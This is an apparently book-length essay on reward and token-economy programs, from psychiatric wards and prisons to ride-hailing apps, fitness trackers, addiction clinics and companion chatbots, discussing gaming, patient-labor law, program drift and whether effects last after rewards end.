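On a ward, one patient's faking rarely changes what the others earn, but ride-hailing drivers can raise one another's pay if enough of them act at once, because the software raises prices when few drivers are available. In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were turning off their apps together for a minute or two before flights landed. The software registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers logged back in to collect the higher fares. They argued that the companies kept too much of each fare.

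Logging off together to raise the price is easier at an airport because the drivers are already waiting in one place and lose almost nothing by going offline briefly. On ordinary streets, each driver would give up possible fares, and anyone who stayed online would get the higher price without giving up any. The report shows that drivers did this at one airport, but not how much they gained or how common it was elsewhere.

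In a campaign called #DeclineNow, couriers for the delivery company DoorDash urged each other to turn down orders that paid less than about seven dollars. The platform offers a declined order to another courier, often for slightly more, so repeated refusals can raise the pay. But the courier who refuses first may not see that order again.

Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner modeled the campaign in *Decline Now* (2025). In their model, couriers as a group always gain on average from refusing low offers, but an individual courier gains from joining only if couriers don't greatly outnumber orders. When many couriers are idle, those who refuse lose out to those who accept. They suggest organizing in shifts to reduce the surplus. The results come from theory and simulation, not from data on DoorDash couriers' earnings, but they help explain why collective refusal is hard to sustain among couriers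 who need the money from their next delivery.

### Shaken phones and higher thresholds

A step counter is easy to fool. In 2015 the artists Tega Brain and Surya Mattu showed in their project *Unfit Bits* that people could log steps by attaching a fitness tracker to a metronome or an electric drill. Press reports from China have since described cheap cradles that rock a phone to add steps, which some buyers use to qualify for insurance discounts. These examples don't show what share of recorded steps are fake.

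Computer scientists study such responses as *strategic classification*, in which people know how a model will classify them and change the data it uses. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, describes this as a game. The operator publishes a rule, and people then alter their data whenever doing so leaves them better off. The operator expects this and picks a rule that will still work after they have done so.

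Suppose a wellness app pays $3 a day to anyone who logs 8,000 steps, and users consider faking 1,000 steps worth the trouble for more than $1. Anyone willing to cheat who has walked more than 5,000 steps will fake the rest. If the company expects this, it can raise the threshold to 11,000. Faking is then worthwhile only for people who have walked more than 8,000 steps, so the company again pays only people who met its original goal. But someone who walked 9,000 steps must now fake 2,000 to get paid, and someone who walked the same distance and won't cheat gets nothing.

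In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues showed that when an operator protects its accuracy against gaming, people who already deserve a good result must do more to prove it, and that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. In the example, a user who values the trouble of faking 1,000 steps at $3 would need at least 10,000 real steps before faking the rest was worthwhile, while other users would need only 8,000.

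Many operators keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, but secrecy may not help. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues found conditions under which hiding a classifier's rule makes the operator's predictions less accurate than publishing it would. People still try to meet a rule they don't know, and their guesses are harder to anticipate than their responses to a known rule. Secrecy also hurts honest users, who cannot work toward a reward if they don't know what earns it.

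### Cheating or resistance

Some patients challenged the rules openly. When Patton began charging tokens for meals, patients told the nurses that the state was obliged to feed them and that keeping them out of the dining room was illegal. Wexler thought the emerging law supported them. If a patient made that argument, lost, and then took a meal without paying, it would be hard to call her a cheat.

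Ayllon also answered a critic who pointed out that patients on token wards eventually turn down unpaid jobs and ask for paid ones. "Crazy they may have been, but not that crazy," the critic wrote, arguing that the program had shown only that patients would rather be paid. Ayllon replied that these patients had never acted this way before, and that the ward had taught them to. Both men thought the patients' choice was reasonable. Staff who complained that patients were exploiting the system would have been objecting to behavior it was designed to teach.

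Whether gaming is wrong depends mostly on whom it harms and whether the person had an honest way to object. An inmate who hides an assault to keep his sticker leaves his victim in danger, and a bad rule would not excuse that. John's lie hurt nobody except possibly himself. Faking steps is harder to judge, because the insurer's other customers may end up paying for the discount. But if the standard price is so high that people can afford only the discounted one, the program penalizes those who cannot walk much, and faking steps becomes a way to avoid an unfair charge.

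The couriers who declined low offers deceived no one. They used a choice the app gave them and told each other when to use it. The airport drivers created an artificial shortage, and passengers who had no part in the dispute paid for it. The drivers' complaint about pay may have been fair, but they were wrong to charge passengers for it. They could pursue that complaint better if the company published its pay formula and let them appeal to someone with the power to change it.

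### What closer surveillance costs

Operators usually respond to gaming by checking more closely, which raises *p* in the model but also leads them to reject some honest work. If they wrongly reject a share *q* of it, honest effort pays only (1 − *q*)*r* − *e*. With *q* at 0.05, honest work on the 8-token chore pays 1.6 instead of 2, and the operator must catch 67.5 percent of fakes instead of 62.5 percent to keep people honest. At *q* = 0.25, honest work pays nothing.

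When few people cheat, most accusations can be wrong even if the detector is fairly good. Suppose 50 of an app's 1,000 users fake their steps, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 40 cheats and about 48 honest users. Those honest users are likely to include people with, for example, a limp or a walking frame, because the detector flags movement that doesn't resemble ordinary walking.

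Closer checking also gives the operator more information about people. The officer at Draper looked at a bed and a patch of floor for a few minutes each morning. To confirm that a walk was real, an app might collect location, heart rate and the time of every trip. It would then have a record of where its users live, work and spend the night, and it might keep it after they stopped using the app.

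The walking app pays Ana about 50 cents a day. If one payment in twenty goes to a faked walk, the city loses an average of two and a half cents a day per user like her. It could accept that loss, or spot-check a few walks and ask about any that look odd, before resorting to recording everyone's movements.

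## How operators choose targets and drift from them

When a city pays people to walk to work, the walkers get exercise and the city gets lighter traffic. When a hospital gives patients tokens for washing dishes, it gets clean dishes, but it is less clear what the patients gain besides the tokens. Tokens can increase either kind of behavior, so who benefits depends largely on which behaviors the operator rewards.

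### Chores as therapy or as savings

Wexler called the Anna program rather successful, judged only by how much more work the patients did. Critics suspected that token wards assigned chores mainly to save labor. Defenders answered that even menial work could train long-stay patients who had few skills and poor prospects. Wexler allowed that the defenders might be right, but cited a 1972 review that cast considerable doubt on whether traditional work therapy was effective.

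The savings were easier to establish. The Mental Health Law Project's *Basic Rights of the Mentally Handicapped* (1973), a booklet by lawyers who campaigned for patients, reports Pennsylvania's 1969 estimate that 11,905 residents were working in its institutions. To replace them, the state would have had to hire 3,302 people, a 28 percent increase in its paid staff, for slightly more than $11 million. These figures imply a paid staff of about 11,800, so working residents slightly outnumbered employees. Each new employee would have replaced about 3.6 residents, so the average working resident did a little more than a quarter of a full-time job.

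The cost was about $3,300 per new employee, or a year of full-time pay at $1.60 an hour, the general federal minimum wage at the time. Pennsylvania seems to have assumed the cheapest possible replacements, so it probably saved more than it estimated. The estimate covered all working residents, whether or not they lived on token wards.

Savings on this scale gave hospitals a reason not to discharge their best workers. Lewis Bartlett, a psychiatrist who had worked in mental hospitals, argued that the hospitals needed useful patients and kept them dependent instead of helping them recover. The booklet describes a woman it calls Mrs. Long, who entered Harlem Valley State Hospital in New York with a diagnosis of alcoholism. She worked in its kitchens and sewing room for 16 years, six and sometimes seven days a week. When she sued for back wages, the state replied that the work had been therapy.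 Expert witnesses pointed out that nobody had entered the work in her record, fitted it to her needs, reviewed it or paid her for it.

A token ward would have answered some of those objections, because its staff recorded the chores and paid for them, though only in tokens. The others would still apply if no one took a patient off dishwashing once she had nothing more to learn from it. Staff who needed clean dishes had a reason to leave her there.

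The judge in *Wyatt v. Stickney* banned involuntary patient labor on hospital maintenance, therapeutic or not, and allowed voluntary maintenance work only if the hospital paid the minimum wage. Under these rules, he did not have to decide what counts as therapy.

### Souder v. Brennan

The *Wyatt* ruling applied only to Alabama. A national rule came from a lawsuit over the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum-wage law, which Congress had extended to hospital employees in 1966. The Department of Labor accepted that working patients could be employees and generally assumed that they were after three months in a job. But in October 1969 it told its regional offices to take no action on the matter. Three patients and two national organizations sued in 1973 to make the department enforce the law. AFSCME, a union of public employees, joined them, partly because unpaid patients were doing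 work that its members might have been paid to do.

Judge Robinson ruled for the patients in his *Declaratory Judgment and Injunction Order*. Under his test, a patient is an employee if the institution gets "any consequential economic benefit" from the work, even if the work also helps the patient. Otherwise, he reasoned, therapy would be the sole justification for thousands of jobs as dishwashers, kitchen helpers and messengers. Hospitals could still pay less productive patients a lower wage by obtaining a certificate under an existing procedure for workers with disabilities.

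A letter from the Department of Labor (1975) shows how strict the test was. A state agency that trained severely disabled people in institutions had asked for an exemption, explaining that each trainee had an individual plan, that most produced little, and that the program prepared them for ordinary jobs. The department replied that these facts did not stop the trainees from being employees. In general, an institution was considered to benefit from a patient's work if someone else would otherwise have to do it. The department made an exception for the first three months of supervised training, up to an hour a day and five hours a week.

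Washing and dressing, two of the target behaviors at Anna, fall on one side of this line, and the hospital chores fall on the other. The current federal regulation, which FindLaw's *Patient workers* reproduces, keeps the distinction. Patients do not become employees just by tidying their own quarters, even if they receive a token payment for it.

The ruling set off suits for back wages around the country. In a 1974 settlement, Maine agreed to pay all its resident workers, regardless of how well they performed or whether the work was therapeutic (Federal Bar Association, 2012). But after the Supreme Court held in 1976 that Congress could not extend the minimum wage to state employees, the Department of Labor went back to ignoring working patients, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. The Court overturned that decision in 1985. Federal regulations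 still include the economic-benefit test and the certificates that allow employers to pay less than the minimum wage. The Department of Labor (2025) withdrew a proposal to phase out the certificates.

Many states had meanwhile ended patient labor altogether, citing their budgets. *Expanding a Sheltered Workshop to Replace Nonpaying Patient Jobs*, an article about one state hospital, describes the reform as long overdue but calls it regrettable that patients lost the benefits of work programs when hospitals closed them. The hospital replaced many of the lost jobs with a workshop where patients made parts for wooden toys.

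States had begun moving patients out of hospitals before the case, so it can at most have sped up the emptying of hospitals in the 1970s that some people also attribute to it. Its effect on work programs is easier to explain. A hospital that had to pay for the work might well prefer one full-time employee to three or four patients who needed supervision, so the ruling protected patients from unpaid labor partly because hospitals stopped giving them work.

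Rules in some states try to preserve patient work while limiting abuse. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services allows voluntary unpaid work that benefits a facility only if the work is therapeutic, the facility has no money left to pay for it, and no staff are laid off as a result. Staff must also review at least every 120 days whether the work still suits the patient, which nobody did for Mrs. Long.

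### The subject and the client

The dispute over chores was part of a wider argument about whom these programs served. Holland (1972), in *Political Implications of Applying Behavioral Psychology*, argued that the person whose behavior a program changes is often not its client. Holland accepted that the techniques worked and thought this made them more dangerous.

Holland's main example was basic training at Fort Ord, a US Army base. Officers and sergeants punched a trainee's card when he passed a barracks inspection or did well on the rifle range. Trainees exchanged their points for movies and weekend passes, and the top third received a promotion and a raise after eight weeks. Holland agreed that trainees must have found this more humane than the usual threats. But the Army had adopted the program to get a better army, so he thought one could judge its worth only by judging the Army's mission.

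Holland made a similar complaint about hospitals, where he thought the rewarded behaviors were often chosen because they pleased the staff. Making beds and sweeping floors might be good for patients, but they were more clearly what the nurses wanted. He also criticized a program of "survival training" that taught kindergarten children to line up and sit quietly.

Among the behaviorists who replied, Skinner argued that institutions already controlled people with threats and punishment, and that people would be less discontented if rewards led them to do what they wanted. Davison and Stuart held that behavior therapists had acted at least as responsibly as members of other professions. Perlin, who directed New Jersey's legal service for mental patients, thought this comparison missed the point because, as he wrote in *Legal Implications of Behavior Modification Programs*, the Constitution sets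 a higher standard than professional custom. He also rejected a psychiatric task force's view that every kind of therapy raises the same moral problems, arguing that patients in behavior programs could neither refuse to take part nor pretend to. John did pretend when he called himself John for the sake of his cigarettes, but Perlin's point about refusal stands.

Skinner's reply defends rewards well as a method, but it does not answer Holland's question about who chose the target. Holland's argument is weakest where an act serves both sides. The warden of the Italian prison wanted less violence, and Pascale and colleagues chose their method partly because he approved it. But the prisoners also stood to gain, since they were the most likely victims of each other's attacks.

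Participants can also choose the targets themselves, though Holland knew of few such cases. He describes a program that paid welfare recipients in "freedom money" for organizing to claim their rights. The founders at first rewarded acts such as attending meetings, but the group soon took over deciding what earned the money and handing it out.

### When the director left

A program with well-chosen targets can still undergo *program drift*, a gradual departure from its written rules or purpose. Bassett and Blanchard (1977), in *Effect of the Absence of Close Supervision*, documented it at the Shelby County Penal Farm in Tennessee, where between 7 and 19 inmates at a time took part in a token economy. Each man had a card that recorded the points he earned, spent, saved and lost in fines.

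At first the program had a full-time director on site and a consultant who came two days a month. The director then took a leave of absence and consulted for only a day or two a month, leaving the technicians to run the program. Under the original rules, an inmate who fell short on a target behavior did not earn the points for it, but the technicians began fining him as well. The cards show that the emphasis shifted from rewarding good conduct to punishing misconduct, and significantly more men dropped out. The director later returned full-time and began to analyze what had happened.

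Suppose an inmate has ten daily tasks worth 10 points each, and the technicians start deducting 10 points for each one he fails. With these invented amounts, an inmate who completes every task still earns 100 points a day, but one who completes half drops from 50 to zero.

| Tasks completed | Points under the original rule | Points with the added fines |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 80 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 |
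| 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | −20 |

If each completed task pays *r* and each failure costs *f*, a man earns nothing unless he completes more than *f*/(*r* + *f*) of his tasks. Here the threshold is half. The best inmate barely notices the fines, while the men who struggle most have a strong reason to leave. If they left, the program's average would rise without anyone behaving better, as seems to have happened through turnover at Draper.

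The study covers one small program whose membership kept changing, and the director's departure may have coincided with other changes. The study is still good evidence that staff can turn a reward program into a punitive one within months. Bassett and Blanchard blame the staff's misuse of the method rather than the method itself. That is fair but incomplete, because an operator who adopts the method also has to staff it, and tired staff may find it easier to punish misconduct than to notice good conduct.

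Programs can also lose their purpose when new people take over. In the interview *Ellen P. Reese*, the psychologist recalls visiting the program for young prisoners at the National Training School in Washington. They earned points that they could spend on high school courses and almost anything in the Sears catalog. After at least three years, social workers who rejected the behavioral part of the program took over. Reese saw the program for only one day, and her account is partisan because she admired it.

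*The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic for children in custody* quotes outside inspectors who visited a British secure training center in October 2020 and found that the green cards staff were supposed to give out as rewards were not readily available. Some staff were reluctant to impose penalties because they expected colleagues not to enforce them, and children said they could do what they wanted.

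### What kept the good programs on course

The successful trials had more supervision than most institutions could provide, such as daily checks at Draper and observers who recorded what Paul and Lentz's staff did.

Shelby County also kept good records, with cards that listed every fine. Anyone who added up the fines during the director's absence could have seen the change. Daily data prevent drift only if someone with the authority to correct the staff reads them in time.

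Judge Robinson's order in *Souder* applied similar supervision to a whole country's institutions. The Department of Labor had to tell each institution to record patients' hours and ask it to inform every resident of their rights in writing and post a notice in each living unit. The notices mattered because patients who know the rule can report a violation on the day it happens. The department also had to keep records of its investigations, with the reasons and results, and make them available to the public every six months.

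### A new goal overnight

In 1972 Holland thought strict reward programs worked only in places like classrooms, wards and cell blocks, because elsewhere it was too hard to tell whether people had met the conditions. He expected computers, large data banks and cashless payment to remove that limit. Software that pays drivers or counts steps has now largely removed it.

Such software would not have drifted as the Shelby County technicians did, but its operator can change the goal for everyone at once. Suppose a company runs the city's walking app and can offer either a plain payment or a prize game, which cost the same. The game gets fewer people to walk but keeps users looking at the app, where the company earns 10 cents a minute from advertising.

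| | Plain payment | Prize game |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user walks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Minutes in the app | 1 | 10 |
| Score if only walks count, at $3 each | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| Score if only advertising counts | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Score if both count | $1.60 | $1.90 |

When the company scores offers only by walks, the app makes the plain payment. If the company adds advertising revenue to the score, the app switches every user to the game, and walks fall from 50 to 30 per 100 offers. Even then, the company can truthfully tell the city that its software still counts each walk as worth $3.

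A hospital could not have changed its goal so smoothly, because its staff can obstruct a bad change just as they can sabotage a good program. A nurse who thinks a new rule is wrong can argue against it, leak it or quietly not apply it. Once a company has automated its offers, only the few people who set the software's goal are in a position to object.

The goal can also be wrong from the start because the company trains the model on whatever is easiest to log. If it records when people open the app but not whether they walk, the model will learn to make offers that get them to open the app.

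An operator can apply a version of the *Souder* test to its own targets by asking whether it would have to pay someone else if participants stopped. A company that rewards users for walking would not, but one that gives points for correcting addresses on its map would need staff to correct them, so those users are closer to the patients in the hospital kitchen. The regulation covers patients, not app users, so the comparison is moral rather than legal. The test also leaves out advertising, which lets a company profit from people's attention even when they do no work for it.

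### What outside auditors can see

The Oxford researchers could show from drivers' own records that Uber's cut had become uneven, but they could not tell what Uber had set its software to maximize. The records might have looked similar whether Uber wanted a larger share of expensive trips or only wanted to match drivers with passengers more quickly.

The inspectors at the secure training center could ask staff and children why the rewards were not working. Drivers can tell an auditor what the software offered them but not why, and even the company's engineers may be unable to explain a particular offer. But the company knows which goal it set and when it changed that goal, so it could keep a dated list of the changes and show it to auditors, much as the Department of Labor had to keep its investigation records available to the public.

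Auditors would also need a measure of the stated purpose that the company does not use to score its offers, such as a count of walks for the walking app. The company could keep a small random group of users on the old goal whenever it changed the software. Offers to 100 users under each goal would probably be enough to detect the example's drop from 50 percent walking to 30 percent, because the difference is almost three times its standard error. Without such a group, auditors could only compare people's behavior before and after the change.

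## What happens when the rewards stop

Comparing users who stay on the old terms with those who move to new ones can show what a change of rewards did, and what remains when an operator withdraws the rewards altogether. Behavior analysts use *maintenance* to mean that changed behavior lasts after the rewards end, and *transfer* to mean that it carries over to other places, for example from a ward to a patient's own kitchen. When neither happens, critics often complain that the program has made people dependent, which can mean several things, some much worse than others.

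### What dependence can mean

Suppose a resident walks to work on 40 percent of days before the city's app starts paying her and on 60 percent of days while it pays. After six months the city ends the payments. The invented figures below show what could happen next.

| | Before | While paid | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps most of the habit | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| Her walking depended on the payment | 40% | 60% | 40% |
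| The payment weakened her own motive | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| A neighbor whom the city never paid | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If she returns to her original 40 percent, the city got extra walks for its money. If she drops to 30 percent, she walks less than she would have if nobody had paid her. The payments brought about 36 extra walks in six months, and a year at the lower rate would cancel them. A hard winter could also push her down to 30 percent, but it would push her neighbor down too, which is why he is included for comparison.

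The operator of an incentive program can become dependent on it even if the person it rewards does not. If a city pays people to walk and then cuts a bus route because so many of them do, it cannot easily stop paying them. Pennsylvania's institutions depended on their working residents in much the same way.

The reversal experiments at Anna and Draper showed that the behavior depended on the tokens, but the Draper results show no sign that the tokens weakened anyone's motives. When the men stopped receiving tokens for morning tasks, they still did about as many as they had before the tokens were introduced. However, few of them probably enjoyed tasks such as making their beds in the first place, so the tokens had little enjoyment to reduce.

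### Years later

The psychologist Alan Kazdin held that operators should expect participants to lose some of their gains when a program ends, unless the operators have planned how to maintain those gains. Most hospital studies were too short to test this. Even Paul and Lentz's trial is a poor test, because most patients in its token program moved to sheltered care, where staff could still prompt and encourage them.

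Stemmers Run Junior High School, on the edge of a large East Coast city, ran a program for students with repeated suspensions that combined tokens with small classes, contracts with parents and the chance to leave school early. While it ran, its students averaged between 0.2 and 1.5 suspensions a year, against 1.9 to 2.9 for a control group. Safer, Heaton and Parker (1982), in *Contingency Management Program for Disruptive Junior High School Students*, traced students from the first two years of the program in 1978 and 1979. Eighty percent had entered senior high school, compared with 40 percent of the controls. They also attended on significantly more days, but the two groups' grades were nearly identical.

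The grades may understate the program's effect. The few control students who reached senior high were probably the strongest of their group, and the program's students matched them even though they included many who might otherwise have dropped out. The entry figures may overstate the effect, because the program promoted most of its students each year, and a student who passes junior high is much more likely to go on to senior high. Safer and colleagues cannot say how much the tokens contributed, since the students also had smaller classes and closer contact between school and home.

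Girls and Boys Town, a charity for troubled young people, ran family-style homes much like Achievement Place. Residents started on tokens, and those who did well moved up to levels where staff relied less on tokens and more on self-control and the ordinary consequences of residents' actions. In *Does graduation from a token economy predict long-term outcomes*, Schwab surveyed 207 former residents an average of 16 years after they left, and 131 from a later group after five years. In the older group, those who had left from the higher levels had more schooling and higher household incomes, and had more often served in the military.

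But residents reached those levels by behaving well, so they might have done better anyway. Schwab adjusted for a rating of how favorable each resident's departure had been. After this adjustment, the level a resident had reached was only marginally related to two outcomes in the older group. In the later group, it predicted military service but none of the 16 other outcomes.

Long follow-ups also lose people. Schwab's surveys reached 42 percent of the older group and 61 percent of the later one. Wodarski and Filipczak (1982), in *Behavioral Intervention in Public Schools*, followed 40 of the 60 adolescents in a Maryland program for disruptive students. If 30 of those 40 had been doing well, the true share among all 60 could have been anywhere from 50 to 83 percent, depending on how the other 20 were doing. Former students in jail or without an address are harder to find than those with a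 job and a phone, so the true share would more likely be near the bottom of that range.

### Weaning people off tokens

Programs that took Kazdin's advice prepared people for life without tokens in several ways, most commonly by *fading*, which means reducing the rewards gradually instead of ending them on a set date. An attendant at Anna might have given a patient two tokens a day for grooming for a month, then one a day, then one on a few unannounced days a week, while still complimenting her appearance.

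Staff could also lengthen the delay between the act and the reward. A patient who has learned to wait until Friday to be rewarded for Monday's work is better prepared for a job with a weekly paycheck. To help the behavior carry over to new settings, several attendants could reward it in different rooms and on trips outside the hospital. Otherwise the patient may learn that grooming earns a reward only when one particular nurse is on duty.

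Token programs work best if another reward takes over from the tokens. *Should Learning Be Its Own Reward?*, published by the American Federation of Teachers, describes a school cafeteria experiment in which children received a token for each day they ate an assigned fruit or vegetable. A child who tries a pear to earn a token may find that she likes pears. Conversation and reading can also become rewarding with practice. Sweeping a ward floor rarely does, so an operator who mostly rewards chores should expect to lose most of the effect when the tokens stop.

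Schwab's results are discouraging because the upper levels at Girls and Boys Town were meant to do much of this. The results are not conclusive, though, since residents were not assigned to levels at random and those who stayed on tokens had also received the rest of the program.

Irregular rewards can make behavior last longer for a reason that has little to do with habit. If every finished task earns a token, a single unpaid task tells the patient that something has changed. If each task has a one-in-five chance of earning one, a run of *n* unpaid tasks happens by bad luck with probability

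0.8ⁿ

If each task has a one in five chance of earning a token, the probability of *n* unrewarded tasks in a row does not fall below 5 percent until *n* reaches 14. At one chance in twenty, *n* must reach 59. The patient keeps working because she cannot yet tell that the tokens have stopped. In a clinic this is useful because it gives other rewards time to take over. If none do, a patient who had a one in twenty chance will have done 59 tasks without reward.

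### Can a reward spoil an interest?

Fading out a reward does not help if the reward itself has damaged a person's reasons for acting. The psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found evidence of this in 1973. They chose nursery-school children who already liked drawing and promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for it. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third got nothing. Two weeks later, the children who had been promised the certificate spent significantly less time drawing than either other group. The surprise certificate did no harm, which suggests that the damage came from agreeing to draw to get a reward.

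Lepper and Greene called this *overjustification*. A child who draws for a certificate may conclude that the certificate was the reason for drawing, and lose interest once there is none to earn. Critics saw the idea as an attack on token economies, but a certificate given once is very different from months of tokens. Two experiments in 1975 seemed to show that repeated rewards left interest intact or increased it, but neither had a comparison group of children who got no rewards.

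Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976), in *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, tested the idea with a program that demonstrably changed behavior. They gave 44 fourth and fifth graders, mostly from poor families, an hour a day to play with four kinds of math games, such as geometric puzzles and peg boards. After 13 days the researchers divided the children into four groups of 11. In three groups, each child had two target games: the two they had played most, the two they had played least, or two they had picked. Three hours on the targets earned credit for a level of the school's math program, which counted toward certificates and trophies. The control group earned the same credit for time on any of the four games.

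While they were earning credit, all three target groups spent more time on their games than comparable children in the control group. When the credit stopped, two of the three groups spent significantly less time on those games than the controls did. The targets differed from child to child, so the adults in the room did not know which group each child was in and could not have influenced the children based on their group.

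This experiment is good evidence that a token program can leave people less inclined to do what it rewarded, but weaker evidence about why. The children had spent extra hours on their target games and may simply have been tired of them. The control group was also rewarded, so the experiment could not detect a loss of interest in math games generally. With 11 children in a group, a few bored ones could shift the result.

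In a University of Chicago dissertation, Goswami examined how long people do less of a task after they stop being paid for it. Participants chose repeatedly between a math problem and a video, and for part of the session one group earned money for choosing math. When the pay ended, that group chose math less often at first, as the theory of overjustification predicts. It then went back to choosing math at least as often as it had before the pay began. This pattern fits taking a break better than losing interest, but one session can't show what happens after a year of tokens.

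The wider dispute was about how to combine the experiments. In 1994 the psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about a hundred of them and concluded that rewards do little harm overall. They found that people lost interest mainly when promised a tangible reward just for doing a task. Critics called the analysis flawed in three 1996 commentaries. Cameron and Pierce replied that a serious critic would have to reanalyze the data, and in 1999 the psychologist Edward Deci and two colleagues did so with 128 experiments. They found that expected tangible rewards reduced people's later interest, while praise tended to increase it. They also objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed in dull tasks, which people had little interest in to begin with.

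The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both found harm when people expected a prize merely for doing something they already enjoyed. They disagreed about how often real programs meet those conditions, and most token wards did not. A patient who has not combed her hair for years has little interest in grooming to lose, whereas a child who reads for pleasure has a good deal of interest to lose by joining a scheme that pays by the page.

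Greene and colleagues distinguish rewards for doing something well from rewards for time spent. The first kind also shows people that they are good at the activity, so it should do less harm. The researchers also cite a finding that adult surveillance can reduce children's interest, so an operator that checks more closely to prevent cheating may weaken the motive it hopes to build.

### Staying off drugs after the payments end

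The best follow-up evidence comes from clinics that reward abstinence, because urine test results don't depend on who is paying. In a common version, each drug-free sample earns a chance to win a prize. *Prize-based contingency management for the treatment of substance abusers* (Benishek, Dugosh and colleagues, 2014) pooled 19 trials that compared this approach with usual treatment.

| When researchers measured drug use | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
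|---|---|---|
| End of the rewards | 0.46 | 0.37 to 0.54 |
| Up to three months later | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Six months later | −0.09 | −0.28 to 0.10 |

Most of the effect lasted for a few months after the rewards stopped, and none was detectable after six. *Follow-up treatment effects of contingency management and motivational interviewing on substance use* (2017), which pooled 84 studies, likewise reports a significant effect of abstinence rewards only at the three-month follow-up. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates* describes a trial with 70 homeless smokers in which rewards brought longer abstinence at first, but six months later the paid and unpaid groups had similar abstinence rates.

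A newer analysis had more encouraging results. Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence*, pooled 23 trials that tested people up to a year after the rewards ended. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high among people who had received rewards, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.44. CHCS (2025), a health policy organization, reported that these people were 22 percent more likely to stay abstinent at a median of 24 weeks, but odds are not the same as likelihood. If 30 of every 100 people in the comparison group were abstinent, an odds ratio of 1.22 would mean about 34 of every 100 in the reward group were, a 14 percent increase in likelihood.

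On Benishek and colleagues' scale, that effect is about 0.11 standard deviations, just above the top of their six-month interval. So the two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and both are compatible with a small or near-zero lasting benefit. Nearly half of the comparison groups in the trials Ginley and colleagues pooled received another substantial treatment, such as cognitive behavioral therapy, which makes even a small advantage more impressive.

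One clinician interviewed for *Smartphone-Based Contingency Management for Patients Who Use Methamphetamine* believed that patients relapse more after rewards end than after cognitive behavioral therapy, because rewards teach no skills. Ginley and colleagues found no such disadvantage on average. The clinician's reasoning still supports combining rewards with therapy. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial that offered cocaine patients therapy, payments for abstinence, both or neither. The payments ended after 12 weeks but still made a difference over 18 months, and patients who got both did best.

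Longer payment may help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ginley and colleagues tested 18 factors and found that only longer treatment improved later abstinence, but testing that many factors will turn up about one by chance. In a trial by Kirby and colleagues, patients on a 36-week program had more cocaine-free tests in weeks 24 to 36 than patients on a 12-week program, but only the 36-week group was still being paid then. This again shows that payment works while it lasts. The longer program alone was not enough to keep people abstinent afterward.

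A treatment that works only while it continues can still be worth having. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure pills even though blood pressure rises when patients stop taking them. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, a report on a Canadian trial, cites research that found lower mortality over a year among people with stimulant use disorder who had received such rewards. When a drug can kill on any given day, three months without it is a real benefit even if the patient later relapses. But a clinic would be wrong to promise a cure while budgeting for only 12 weeks of treatment.

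Exercise follows a similar pattern. In 2021 a team led by the behavioral scientist Katy Milkman reported on more than 50 four-week digital programs, many of them with small rewards, for about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Forty-five percent of the programs significantly increased visits while they ran, but only 8 percent, or about four programs, had a measurable effect afterward, and chance could account for one or two of those. The most successful program paid people a little extra for coming back after a missed workout. This helped for four weeks, but an operator that kept it up for a year would be rewarding lapses, as the walking app did with Ben.

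### Rewards with no planned end

A clinic succeeds when a patient leaves and does not need to return, but a company that sells subscriptions may lose money when a customer does the same. If a language app charges $10 a month, someone who learns enough in four months pays $40, and someone who practices for two years pays $240. Satisfied learners may recommend the app to friends, which gives the company some reason to teach them well. But if a reward policy is trained on renewals, recommendations don't affect it unless someone decides to count them.

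Withdrawing rewards is a fair test of a reward system when its operator says that it builds a skill, a habit or better health. Other rewards, such as a driver's wages, should continue, and they haven't failed if she would stop carrying passengers without them.

Schools that teach with AI software make that kind of promise. At Alpha School, a private American chain, pupils study core subjects with adaptive software for about two hours a day and earn a school currency for meeting their goals. By Greene and colleagues' reasoning, it matters what the pupils are paid for. A child paid for mastering a lesson on fractions learns that she can do fractions, but a child paid for minutes at the screen learns only that somebody wanted her there. High scores during term can't show whether pupils would keep learning without the payments. The school could find out by ending the payments in one subject for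 half its pupils, chosen at random, and comparing how much the two halves study and learn over the next term.

Streaks, which count the consecutive days someone has used an app, work in the opposite way from rewards that are gradually faded out. A streak can't be exchanged for anything, so it is not a token, but it becomes more valuable to the user the longer she continues. If she misses a day, she loses a count of 5 in the first week and a count of 300 after ten months, by which time a well-designed program would have reduced the reward to almost nothing. She may end up doing the shortest possible lesson just before midnight to protect the number. A company that wanted her to leave with a skill could end the streak at a set goal, such as 100 days, and then test what she had learned.

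Companion chatbots, which converse as a friend or partner would, raise the problem of unpredictable rewards because their replies are the reward. If most replies are ordinary and an occasional one is unusually funny or affectionate, a lonely user has a reason to send another message. The patient had a similar reason to do another task when one in twenty was rewarded, but the attendants planned to stop those rewards.

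Early drafts of California's SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. The legislature removed that clause before passing the bill, which the governor signed in October 2025. The law requires companies to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and, at least every three hours of continuous use, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

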